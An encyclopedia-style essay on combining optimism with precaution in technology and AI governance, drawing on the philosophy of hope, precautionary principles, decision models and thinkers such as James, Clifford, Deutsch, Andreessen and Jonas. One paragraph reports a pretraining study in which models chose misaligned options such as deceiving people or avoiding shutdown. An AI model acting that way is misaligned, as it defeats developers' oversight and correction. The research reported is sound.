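# Combining optimism with precaution in technology governance and AI safety work

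## What optimism, hope, precaution and complacency mean

Combining optimism with precaution means pursuing what a technology could do for people, in the belief that success is within reach, while acting early against the harm it could do. Doing both is difficult whenever people must decide about a technology before they know its effects, as they now constantly must with artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who work on technology and its dangers hold that without hope nobody would build anything or make it safe. Others warn that hope makes people careless. Part of this disagreement is about words, because people commonly use "hope" and "optimism" to mean the same thing, and tend to include in both the further belief that their own effort changes the result. Much of the real disagreement is about whether people act because they expect things to go well or because they think that what they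 do makes a difference.

The disagreement is also very old. In Hesiod's version of the Pandora myth, all the evils escape from a jar and only hope stays inside, and interpreters have never agreed on why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes competing readings, including one in which hope is a good that comforts people and rouses them to activity, and another in which it is one more evil, the idle hope of a man who should be working for his living.

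### Hope without optimism

In its plainest sense, optimism is the expectation that things will probably go well. Some writers mean more by the word. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, treats it as a stance committed to the view that good prevails over bad, and the economist Paul Romer divides it into two kinds.

Most philosophers start from what they call the standard account of hope, on which hoping for something consists of wanting it and believing it possible. In R. S. Downie's representative version from 1963, the hoper must desire the outcome, and the outcome must fall within a range of physical possibility that includes the improbable but excludes the certain. J. P. Day wrote more formally in 1969 that a person hopes that *p* if she wishes that *p* and thinks that *p* has some degree of probability, however small. Nobody hopes for what she already regards as settled,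 but almost no philosopher sets a lower limit on how probable the outcome must seem. Optimism, by contrast, requires thinking the outcome more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people would infer from the evidence.

The usual illustration is a patient whose doctors give her one chance in twenty of recovering. She wants to recover and knows that a few people in her position do, so she meets both conditions for hope. She is not an optimist, because she expects to die. She also understands the odds, and would turn down an even-money bet on her own recovery. She can start the treatment and write her will without being inconsistent.

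The standard account faces what philosophers call the despair objection. A second patient could have the same illness, the same odds and the same desire to live, and yet despair. The two women's desires and beliefs are identical, so something else must separate hope from despair. In *The Focus Theory of Hope*, Chignell argues that the missing element is attention. The hopeful patient is disposed to dwell on recovery as something that could happen, while the despairing one dwells on how improbable it is. Rival proposals locate the difference in mental imagery or in the person's attitude to whatever outside force will decide the outcome, and at least one philosopher thinks a richer notion of desire would be enough to repair the standard account. Chignell's answer fits ordinary cases without requiring the hopeful person to misjudge her chances. On his view, to hope is to want an outcome, believe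 it is possible but not certain, and be disposed to dwell on its possibility. Philosophers also dispute how such an attitude can sustain effort against long odds, which is a harder problem than defining it.

Because hope excludes certainty, a hopeful person has to grant that what they hope for may not happen. Seneca thought this was a reason to give up hope and attend to the present instead. He compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him. One can agree that the two are bound together without giving up hope. If hope always comes with an awareness of possible failure, it leaves room to prepare for failure, which a forecast of success may not.

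### Precaution, weak and strong

Precaution means acting to prevent a harm before it is certain to happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as a case where regulators failed to do this. They disregarded the chance of harm because there was no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

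Taking precautions does not require pessimism. Householders who buy fire insurance usually expect the house to stand. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew an explicit parallel between hope, which he describes as acting as if a desired prospect had a good chance of coming about, and precaution, which he describes as acting as if a feared one did. Critics reply that hopeful people seldom pretend the odds are better than they are, and instead judge the actual odds good enough to try. The same seems true of precaution. Householders buy insurance because even a small chance of losing everything justifies the premium, not because they are acting as if the house will burn.

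A precautionary principle turns this attitude into a rule for how far the possibility of serious harm justifies restricting an activity. Writers commonly sort the many such rules into weak and strong versions.

The weak version amounts to "uncertainty is no excuse for inaction". According to the philosopher Ahteensuu (2022), its best-known statement is probably Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle leaves open which measures a government should adopt, and the word "cost-effective" means that expense still matters.

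The strong version of the principle allows no activity until someone has shown it to be safe. People usually cite the statement from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread as the stronger counterpart to Rio. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed there that people should take precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, a Penn State teaching page, describes a strong version that goes further, in which costs do not count at all.

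If a technology must be "shown to be safe", its proponents have to establish safety up to some threshold, where previously opponents had to establish harm up to some threshold. Critics have attacked this requirement as impossible to meet, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that criticism as a misreading. The real dispute is over where to set the threshold and who has to produce the evidence. The burden of proof also affects how much is learned, because a company that must demonstrate safety has a motive to study its product, while one whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to.

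The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to both versions of the precautionary principle. He takes the strong version to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulating also carries possible risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, which leaves the decision-maker no permitted option. He thinks the weak version avoids this problem only because it is trivial, since everybody already agrees that absolute proof is unnecessary.

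The paralysis objection succeeds against a rule that any risk can trigger. But most formulations specify serious or irreversible harm, and the dangers of acting and of refraining are rarely equal, so a regulator can usually tell which is worse. Still, Sunstein is right that precautions can create new dangers, and any sensible version of the principle has to count them. The triviality objection looks weaker, because people have often used the lack of final proof to argue against regulation even when there was some evidence of harm. The Rio wording rules out that argument.

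### Complacency and fatalism

Complacency is doing too little about a danger because one expects it to be small or expects someone or something else to deal with it. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Danaher points out that fatalism can be optimistic as well as pessimistic, since a fatalist may think the future is fixed and will be very good.

An example from the literature on precaution, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, shows how the two are related. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities could add iron acetate to the water. Some scientists think the lake will recover only with the treatment, some think it will recover by itself, and others think it will die in any case. The chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink from the lake. Hansson scores that harm at −5 and the death of the lake at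 −12.

| | Lake recovers only if treated | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone convinced that the lake will recover anyway sees no point in treating it, and neither does someone convinced that it will die anyway. In both columns, the treatment costs 5 and makes no difference to the lake. Complacency and fatalism start from opposite forecasts, but both conclude that effort is not worth making. Only a person who takes the first column seriously has a reason to act.

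Either conclusion may be right. If the lake will recover on its own, leaving it alone is sensible. Whether a response is "too little" depends on how it compares with the danger, so being cheerful is not enough to show that people are complacent.

Taking the first column seriously depends on efficacy, the belief that an action, one's own or a group's, changes the chance of the outcome. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a review of research on hope and climate change, separates personal efficacy, the sense that one can personally help make a difference, from societal efficacy, the sense that society can address the problem. A person can easily believe that humanity can handle climate change and that she herself can contribute nothing. The review also discusses "hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", which means hope that soothes distress without making people readier to act. It describes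 another form of hope based on the idea that climate action is not needed. This is hope in the everyday sense, but it is much closer to complacent optimism than to the attitude of the patient with one chance in twenty.

Conditional optimism is the view that things can go well, but only if people do certain things. The name comes from Romer. William James had already described a similar view, meliorism, which he placed between optimism and pessimism because it treats the world's salvation as possible but not necessary. Despite the name, a conditional optimist need not expect things to go well. A person may believe that a treatment would save a lake and also believe that the authorities will never pay for it.

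If the authorities cannot tell which opinion is correct, even cautious rules disagree about what they should do. Under the maximin rule, they choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, while the worst result of treatment is −17, with a dead lake and contaminated water, so they should do nothing. Under minimax regret, they choose the option that could fall least far short of the best available choice. Treatment can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so they should choose treatment. Hansson defends maximin as the properly precautionary rule because precaution is about avoiding the worst case. Supporters of minimax regret answer that a sound rule should give some weight to the benefits that people forgo. Neither rule uses probabilities, so people can settle on a precaution without a forecast. But because the rules can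 disagree, the advice to "be careful" does not always settle whether to step in or hold back.

### Why AI makes the question pressing

The large benefits expected from AI and the worst fears about it both mainly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Enthusiasts expect it to prevent cancers, slow ageing and make material goods abundant. Many researchers also regard it as an existential risk, one that could bring human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Often the same people hold both views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI's builders describe its future as "miraculous or apocalyptic", sometimes in the same breath. The head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, whose field is getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, put the odds that AI kills humanity within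 the next decade at over 10%. Someone who puts the odds only slightly above 10% can still expect things to go well, but that is an enormous risk by any ordinary standard. It is also a strong reason for AI safety work, the research, testing and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

Public debate mostly uses two labels that blur these distinctions. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes accelerationists as people who want to expand AI's capabilities as fast as possible, unhindered by government meddling or by safety concerns they consider overhyped. The mainstream form of this position combines a forecast (extreme optimism about AI's effects on society) with a policy (a libertarian approach to regulation). But some of the movement's core supporters have reached the same policy without the reassuring forecast, arguing that people should not worry too much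 about AI driving humans extinct because evolution has always involved such replacements.

"Doomer" is an even looser term. Vox uses it for someone who thinks building AI is near-certain to cause human extinction unless the speed and direction of the work are drastically limited. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, groups Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei thinks AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide it carefully, but he runs one of the companies building it, which is much closer to conditional optimism than to doom. Yudkowsky thinks Amodei's company will probably get everyone killed. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates people who find extinction plausible enough to justify trade-offs from people who find it highly probable. It puts Yudkowsky in the more pessimistic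 group and adds that people in that group generally think trying to prevent extinction is worthwhile, even though the attempt will probably fail. The label "doomer" hides the fact that these pessimists are not fatalists.

The labels also attribute a temperament. The Effective Altruism Forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* objects that the word turns a belief based on current arguments and evidence into a deeper property of the person. People revise a probability estimate more easily than an identity. The field also has more than two camps, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) stresses its range of competing voices and ideologies. AlgorithmWatch, which takes long-term risks seriously but does not want them to be the sole focus, complains that debating whether AI is a saviour or an existential threat draws attention away from highly capable models that already need governing.

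## How expecting success changes the decision to act

Someone deciding whether to make an effort needs two estimates: the chance of a good outcome if she does nothing, and the chance if she tries. Labels such as "optimist" and "doomer" describe only how likely a person thinks a good outcome is. An optimist and a doomer can therefore have equally good reasons to act, and people who share a forecast can rightly make opposite choices.

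### The difference an effort makes

A small model makes this exact. It is only an illustration: the numbers are invented and come from no published source. Let p0 be the chance of a good outcome without the effort and p1 the chance with it. Let V be the value of the good outcome and c the cost of the effort, in the same units. Making the effort adds (p1 − p0)V to the expected value, so it pays when

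(p1 − p0)V > c.

If V is 1,000 and c is 50, the effort is worth making when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Four people who disagree about the chances would decide as follows.

| | Chance without the effort | Chance with the effort | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent optimist | 0.95 | 0.97 | 20 | No |
| Fatalist | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 | No |
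| Conditional optimist | 0.40 | 0.60 | 200 | Yes |
| Gloomy but active | 0.05 | 0.15 | 100 | Yes |

The complacent optimist and the fatalist each expect to gain only 20 by acting, so neither acts, as with the dying lake. (A strict fatalist would put the gain at zero.) The gloomy but active person has an outlook much like the fatalist's, but she acts because she expects trying to raise her chance of success from 5% to 15%. The decision depends on how much trying raises the chance of success, not on how high that chance is.

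The starting chance of success does limit how much effort can raise it, though. Someone who already puts the chance at 0.95 can raise it by at most 0.05. That gain is worth 50, which does not exceed the cost, so no plan would justify the effort to her. Someone who thinks things will go badly if left alone sees much more room for improvement, and may believe that the right effort would raise the chance from 0.02 to 0.90. Expecting success anyway therefore weakens the case for effort, even though optimism about what effort can achieve strengthens it.

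A single forecast can't distinguish a conditional optimist from someone who thinks effort makes no difference. To give one number, the optimist has to guess whether anyone will make the effort. If she thinks the odds of that are even, she may answer 0.50. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 0.50 with or without the effort will give the same answer, but has no reason to act.

The size of the stakes matters too. If V were 10,000, raising the probability of success by half a percentage point would be enough, and all four people should act. This is why people who fear an existential risk often think that even a slim chance of reducing it justifies a lot of work. But nobody can estimate such small differences well, which weakens this reasoning. An effort can also backfire, and if it makes p1 lower than p0, large stakes count against acting.

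### When success depends on others

Few organisations can make a technology safe alone, so each has to consider what the others will do. For example, ten organisations might each choose whether to contribute 1 unit to a project that succeeds if at least six contribute. Success is worth 5 units to each organisation that benefits. Each organisation thinks the others are all equally likely to contribute, independently of one another.

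Suppose first that all ten organisations share the benefit whether or not they contribute. The project needs six contributors to succeed, so one organisation's contribution changes the result only if exactly five of the other nine contribute. Since contributing costs 1 and success is worth 5, contributing is worthwhile only if the probability that exactly five others contribute is above 0.2.

Now suppose that only contributors benefit. An organisation that joins gets its benefit of 5 if at least five others join, so joining is worthwhile when the probability of that is above 0.2.

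| Chance that each other organisation contributes | Everyone benefits: chance that exactly five others contribute | Only contributors benefit: chance that at least five others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.017 (don't contribute) | 0.02 (don't contribute) |
| 0.5 | 0.246 (contribute) | 0.50 (contribute) |
| 0.9 | 0.007 (don't contribute) | 0.999 (contribute) |

If everyone benefits from the project, both despair and overconfidence stop organisations from contributing. Contributing is worthwhile for one of the ten organisations only if each of the others has between about a 0.44 and 0.67 chance of contributing. If that chance is 0.9, the project has a 99% chance of succeeding without the tenth organisation, which can reasonably keep its money. If all ten are equally confident and reason this way, nobody contributes and the project fails. If only contributors benefit, contributing is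 worthwhile once the others' chance is above about 0.37, and more confidence always strengthens the case for it. Some conditional optimists claim that shared belief in success raises the odds. On this model, whether they are right depends partly on who benefits.

*Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experimental game of this kind, in which two participants each sort 56 items and must recycle 84 between them to get the group benefit. Neither can reach 84 alone, so a participant who expects the other to do nothing would expect her own effort to be wasted. She also gains nothing from recycling more than the two of them need.

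Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member is less likely to be decisive. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021), which analyses projects that reward everyone once enough people contribute, concludes that large groups may struggle to cooperate. If the invented example had a hundred organisations and a threshold of sixty, with the same payoffs, the probability of being decisive would never rise above about 0.08, so no degree of confidence in the others would make contributing worthwhile.

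The philosopher William James described a similar situation on a train in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). A few robbers can loot a carriage of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone backs him up. James argued that if every passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. But he considered only the fear of acting alone. A passenger who is certain that the others will rise could also stay seated and leave them to fight the robbers.

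In that case, it would help the organisations to know how many others have committed, rather than just to be confident. If six of the ten have committed and each knows about the other five, each of the six is decisive, and any one that dropped out would save 1 and lose 5.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast may lead people to act differently and so change the outcome, which cannot happen with a forecast of when Halley's comet will return. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a story about a bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in ways that make it true.

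After the bank fails, the people who spread the rumour can point to the failure as proof that they were right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition. He requires that the belief cause the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflected the facts. Pessimism in the ten-organisation example could easily work this way. Each organisation holds back because it expects the others to, and when the project fails, all of them conclude that it never had a chance.

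In another of Merton's examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI, where talk of a race could push China into racing, whether or not it is doing so now.

Hopeful beliefs can also fulfil themselves, at least for a while. In an investment bubble, as Biggs describes it, money from later investors pays the returns promised to earlier ones, which makes the scheme look sound and draws in more people. Charles Ponzi offered investors in Boston 40% after 90 days, and soon 50% after 45 days. His scheme could not produce any value, so confidence could keep it going only until the new money ran out.

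A self-defeating forecast can lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation. The warnings helped spur advances in farming that made the famine unlikely. People may have prevented the harm by taking the warning seriously, so it would be a mistake to count such a forecast as simply wrong.

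The same forecast can encourage effort or discourage it, depending on who hears it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, notes that a sense of inevitability can keep the favoured side's supporters at home or rouse the side that is behind. In the conditional optimist's example, the chance of success is 0.40 without the effort and 0.60 with it. If good news encourages people, so that the chance of their making the effort equals the published forecast, a forecast of 0.9 produces a real chance of 0.58, and a forecast of 0.1 produces one of 0.42. If good news instead makes people relax by the same amount, the two results are swapped. In both cases the real chance stays between 0.40 and 0.60, because the forecast affects it only by changing whether people make the effort.

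When people act on a forecast, sometimes no forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified example about Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so whatever chance the forecaster announces is wrong. The forecaster can solve this by giving a separate forecast for each possible action, in this case many cases without distancing and few with it. Those forecasts remain correct whatever the policy makers decide, provided that they affect the outcome only through that decision.

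*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because the public's reaction could falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them on average. Perdomo shows that such forecasts can be found efficiently but can also be useless. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could choose at random between announcing a probability of a large outbreak slightly above one half and one slightly below. Large outbreaks would follow about half the time, so the forecaster's record would look excellent, but the forecasts would give no useful guidance about what to do.

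*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that people who trust a gloomy forecast may give up and so make it come true. This is a good reason to publish p0, the forecast if no one acts, separately from p1, the forecast if people do. The paper recommends wording such as "if no action is taken, then ..." to avoid sounding fatalistic. That is an improvement, but it gives readers only p0. They also need to know how much action would help, or the forecast will frighten them without giving them a reason to act.

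Descriptions of AI can affect AI systems, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text, some of it about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch, changing only the material about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised this to 51%, while documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

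The good examples also helped in scenarios that the added documents had not covered, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. The harm from the bad examples did not carry over to those scenarios, and after further training, the model with the extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. So the experiment is much better evidence that good examples help than that gloomy writing about AI does damage. The helpful documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations and explained why the systems had avoided the harmful choice, rather than making reassuring forecasts.

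### Believing in order to succeed

James thought that a person's belief could also help to make itself true. He imagined being stuck while climbing in the Alps, with a terrible leap as the only escape. He had never made such a leap, so he had no evidence that he could. If he was confident, his feet would be steady and he would get across, but if he doubted himself, he would hesitate until he was exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair and fall. James concluded that in a case like this it is wise to believe what one wants to be true, because success depends partly on the belief.

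Unlike in the simple model, the climber's chance of success, p1, depends on her state of mind. Suppose that she has a 0.8 chance if she is confident and a 0.4 chance if she is not. A companion who tells her "you can probably do this" may make the statement true by giving her confidence. This does not justify thinking success is certain, since one confident climber in five would still fall.

James was arguing against the English mathematician William Clifford, who held in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who doubts that his old ship, full of emigrants, is seaworthy. Repairs would be expensive, and he talks himself into sincerely believing that all will be well. The ship sinks with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford judged him guilty of their deaths, and thought he would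 have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe.

The two examples are compatible because confidence steadies the climber's legs, but it does not strengthen the owner's planks and leads him to skip an inspection. James himself accepted this kind of limit. He wrote that preference "can only obscure the judgment" where the facts do not depend on us, as with the movements of the stars or the events of the past.

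In real decisions, people often have to judge a danger and then carry out a difficult plan, and the belief that helps them carry out the plan can distort their judgment of the danger. Suppose the climber could also wait for rescuers, who have a 0.7 chance of reaching her in time, while even a confident leap has only a 0.6 chance of success. She should wait, but if she has already convinced herself that she cannot miss, she will jump and lower her chance of surviving. James avoided this difficulty by making the leap the only way out, since an inflated belief can do little harm when there is nothing left to choose.

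She might try to judge the gap coldly first and then commit herself. Clifford doubted that people can do this, arguing that nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate the question as fairly as someone in real doubt. He may have overstated the point, but organisations have good reason to take it seriously. If the people building something need to believe in it, somebody else should check whether it is safe.

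James and Clifford disagree partly about what "belief" means. James measured belief by willingness to act, and described faith as readiness to act in a cause whose success is not guaranteed. A person can have that sort of faith while honestly estimating the chance of success at 0.6, or even 0.1. Clifford thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not yet justify belief. His follower on the mountain can jump because jumping gives her the best chance, rather than freeze as James suggested she would. The remaining disagreement is about psychology, namely whether people can try their hardest while keeping the true odds in mind. If they can, they don't need an inflated belief in success.

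In his preface, James limited his argument to defending a person's right to indulge a faith "at his personal risk". That right covers the climber, who risks her own life, but not the shipowner, who risked his passengers' lives, or the developer of a dangerous technology, who may risk other people's. James wanted to see the courage of commanders who had considered everything that might go wrong and made "every provision to minimize disaster" in case of defeat.

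### Emotion, stamina and duty

Mood affects a person's estimates of p0, p1 and c, which the simple model takes as given. A frightened person may overestimate the danger or think a manageable task impossible, and a cheerful one may overlook the cost.

The model also treats the effort as happening all at once, but much of the work on dangerous technologies takes years. Suppose the conditional optimist's project takes ten years and is worth nothing if she abandons it. If she has a 5% chance of giving up each year, she will finish about 60% of the time, and the expected gain falls from 200 to 120. With a 10% chance of giving up each year, the gain is about 70. At 15% it is about 39, less than the cost of 50. If hope helps people keep going, it can therefore make an effort worthwhile without making anyone's forecast more optimistic. Only experiments can establish whether hope has this effect,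 and how strongly.

Finally, some people act from duty. A nurse may stay with a patient whom nobody can save, and an engineer may refuse to sign a false safety certificate even though she knows a colleague will sign it. They may value the act itself, apart from its results. If doing the right thing were worth 40 to the complacent optimist or the fatalist in the first table, their total would be 60, and either would act without any change in forecast. Others treat duty as separate from the sum and would act even if the sum came out against it.

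## The argument that progress needs optimists, and the case for precaution

Clifford's shipowner trusted an old ship that he had not inspected, and his passengers drowned. A society that let no ship sail until someone had proved it safe would not lose passengers that way, but its shipbuilders would learn very little about building better ships. The British physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that this sort of caution has held back almost every society in history. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that nobody has the right to gamble on a technology that puts all of humanity at risk.

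### Deutsch's principle of optimism

Deutsch's central claim, which he calls the principle of optimism, is that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". Optimism in his sense is "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When people try to improve something and fail, he thinks it is always because they did not know enough in time.

The argument begins with physics. For any change that people might want to make to the world, either the laws of nature forbid it or people could bring it about if they knew how. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health. So a cure is possible even for diseases that nobody can treat today, and Deutsch applies the same reasoning to ageing. (He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that made up someone's personality.)

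He also holds that people can create the knowledge they lack, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that this process has no fundamental limit. But nobody can foresee what it will produce, since knowing a future discovery would mean having already made it. In a 2023 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he imagined asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would supply all the electricity people wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. Research limited to subjects that looked relevant in 1900 would never have led to nuclear power.

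So a society cannot know in advance which research it will need. If it forbids whatever it does not know to be safe, it also forbids some of the work that would have cured its diseases or averted its disasters, and it never finds out what it missed. A 2017 blog post on *The Beginning of Infinity* quotes Deutsch's description of a pessimistic civilisation as one that thinks it immoral to act in ways that people have not tried many times before, and that cannot see that the benefits of doing so might outweigh the risks.

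Deutsch defines blind optimism, or recklessness, as "proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen". The opposite error, blind pessimism, is "avoiding everything not known to be safe", which he equates with the precautionary principle. His definition fits only the strong version of the principle. A government that follows the weaker wording of the Rio Declaration can approve a technology without knowing it to be safe. But he has a good argument against the strong version. Standing still is not known to be safe either, because nobody can be sure that present knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that present wealth would be enough to deal with an unforeseen disaster.

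Deutsch illustrates the optimist's attitude with an old story. A prisoner condemned to death wins a year's delay by promising the king that he will get the royal horse to talk. He explains to a fellow prisoner that within the year the horse, the king or he himself might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also persuade the king to repeal the law, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each of these is unlikely, but only one has to work. With twenty independent ways out, each with a 5% chance, the prisoner would have a 64% chance of escaping.

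The story makes gambling look wiser than it usually is, because the prisoner has nothing to lose, while a free man would be a fool to make the same promise. Deutsch does think that a society that stops learning is under a sentence of death. In the podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), he told Sam Harris that a nearby supernova or something similar would eventually destroy a civilisation that had settled into unchanging comfort, unless it did something about the threat. But he was speaking of tens or hundreds of millions of years, and on that timescale, spending a few decades testing a technology adds almost nothing to the danger. The diseases and wars people already face are a much better reason to hurry.

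Deutsch is a conditional optimist. He told Harris that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation or the human species, and that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". He found it plausible that people would learn to keep civilisation stable indefinitely, but also that they would not. He called the fear of failing "very rational", because without it people would not put enough work into preventing failure.

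Deutsch's principle also gives no estimate of the odds, since the existence of a solution does not show how likely anyone is to find it by a given date. The principle opposes fatalism. Deutsch points out that when President Kennedy argued for going to the moon in 1962, the rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. For much of the project, nobody could have calculated its chances. Kennedy expected it to succeed, but Deutsch insists that this was not a judgement of probability. People joined because they believed that knowledge could solve the remaining problems, a belief closer to efficacy than to a forecast.

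### Andreessen's case against slowing down

In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which uses a similar faith in knowledge to attack precaution. According to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety*, he believes technological progress, powered by free markets, will invariably make society better. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his list of "enemies", which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list includes the precautionary principle, existential risk, risk management and tech ethics. He considers them all part of a campaign that has demoralised society for six decades.

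AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims from Andreessen's manifesto, quotes him as writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded discussion of it.

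Andreessen is right that delay has victims. If a treatment would save a thousand people a year, a year of needless testing lets a thousand people die, and hardly anyone will blame the officials who ordered it. But he can conclude that slowing AI is always wrong only by ignoring any deaths that slowing it might prevent. Suppose, to invent a figure, that advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, about one in six of the deaths that now occur. In a world of about 8 billion people, a year's delay would prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point, even without counting future generations. Nobody knows whether a delay would do that, and a badly designed one could raise the risk.

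Deutsch's argument does not support the manifesto's conclusions. He thinks progress is always possible, while Andreessen expects it whenever markets are free. Deutsch trusts traditions of criticism, and he writes that the most important knowledge in an optimistic civilisation's institutions is how to detect and eliminate errors. Risk management, which Andreessen lists among the manifesto's enemies, is partly an attempt to do that. When Walker asked Deutsch whether he would ever halt a technology, he conceded that there might be an argument for a moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but he worried that bad actors would ignore it.

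Andreessen's history is also doubtful. He claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. Yet Sunstein (2003), himself a critic of the principle, traces it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s and to the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982. The economist John Quiggin (2023) complains that Andreessen overlooks solar power, the biggest example in favour of techno-optimism. Annual additions of solar capacity grew from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts, nearly the total capacity of the world's nuclear plants. Markets now drive most of that growth, but governments supported it generously at the start, so it is poor evidence for leaving technology to markets alone.

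### Jonas and the priority of the bad forecast

Jonas set out the opposing case in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that technology had changed the nature of human action. People's actions could now alter the whole world, and past experience gave little guidance about their effects. He concluded that, whatever the possible gain, the "existence or essence" of humanity as a whole must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

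To apply this, Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", which uses fear to discover what is at stake. When people are truly uncertain about what a powerful technology will do, they should give priority to the worse forecast. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Heuristics of Fear* explains that they should do so even if the bad outcome is not the likelier one, because it may be irreversible. Jonas's rule therefore does not require pessimism. An engineer may think her invention will very probably do good and still have to hold it back because of a small chance that it would end humanity.

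The rule resembles maximin, under which the dying lake should be left untreated because that option has the less terrible worst case. Jonas confines the rule to cases where humanity is at stake, which makes it much easier to accept. It also fits the limit James put on his defence of faith, which covered only personal risk, since anyone who stakes the human species puts other people at risk too.

One difficulty is that an imaginative person can supply a catastrophic forecast for almost anything. Deutsch raised a version of this objection in his conversation with Walker. He complained that if someone admits to even a one-in-a-million chance that AI will destroy civilisation, the other side can call that far too high and demand any sacrifice to avoid it. He thinks such numbers describe only what is in somebody's mind, and that people should instead discuss what would happen if somebody built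 a particular machine. Pinker was more charitable, answering that putting a number on a belief can keep people from being swayed by vivid stories.

Deutsch's objection works against a precautionary rule that applies whenever disaster is merely possible. It works less well when people can describe how the disaster would happen, as they can with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Such a danger remains even if people refuse to quantify it, and somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead.

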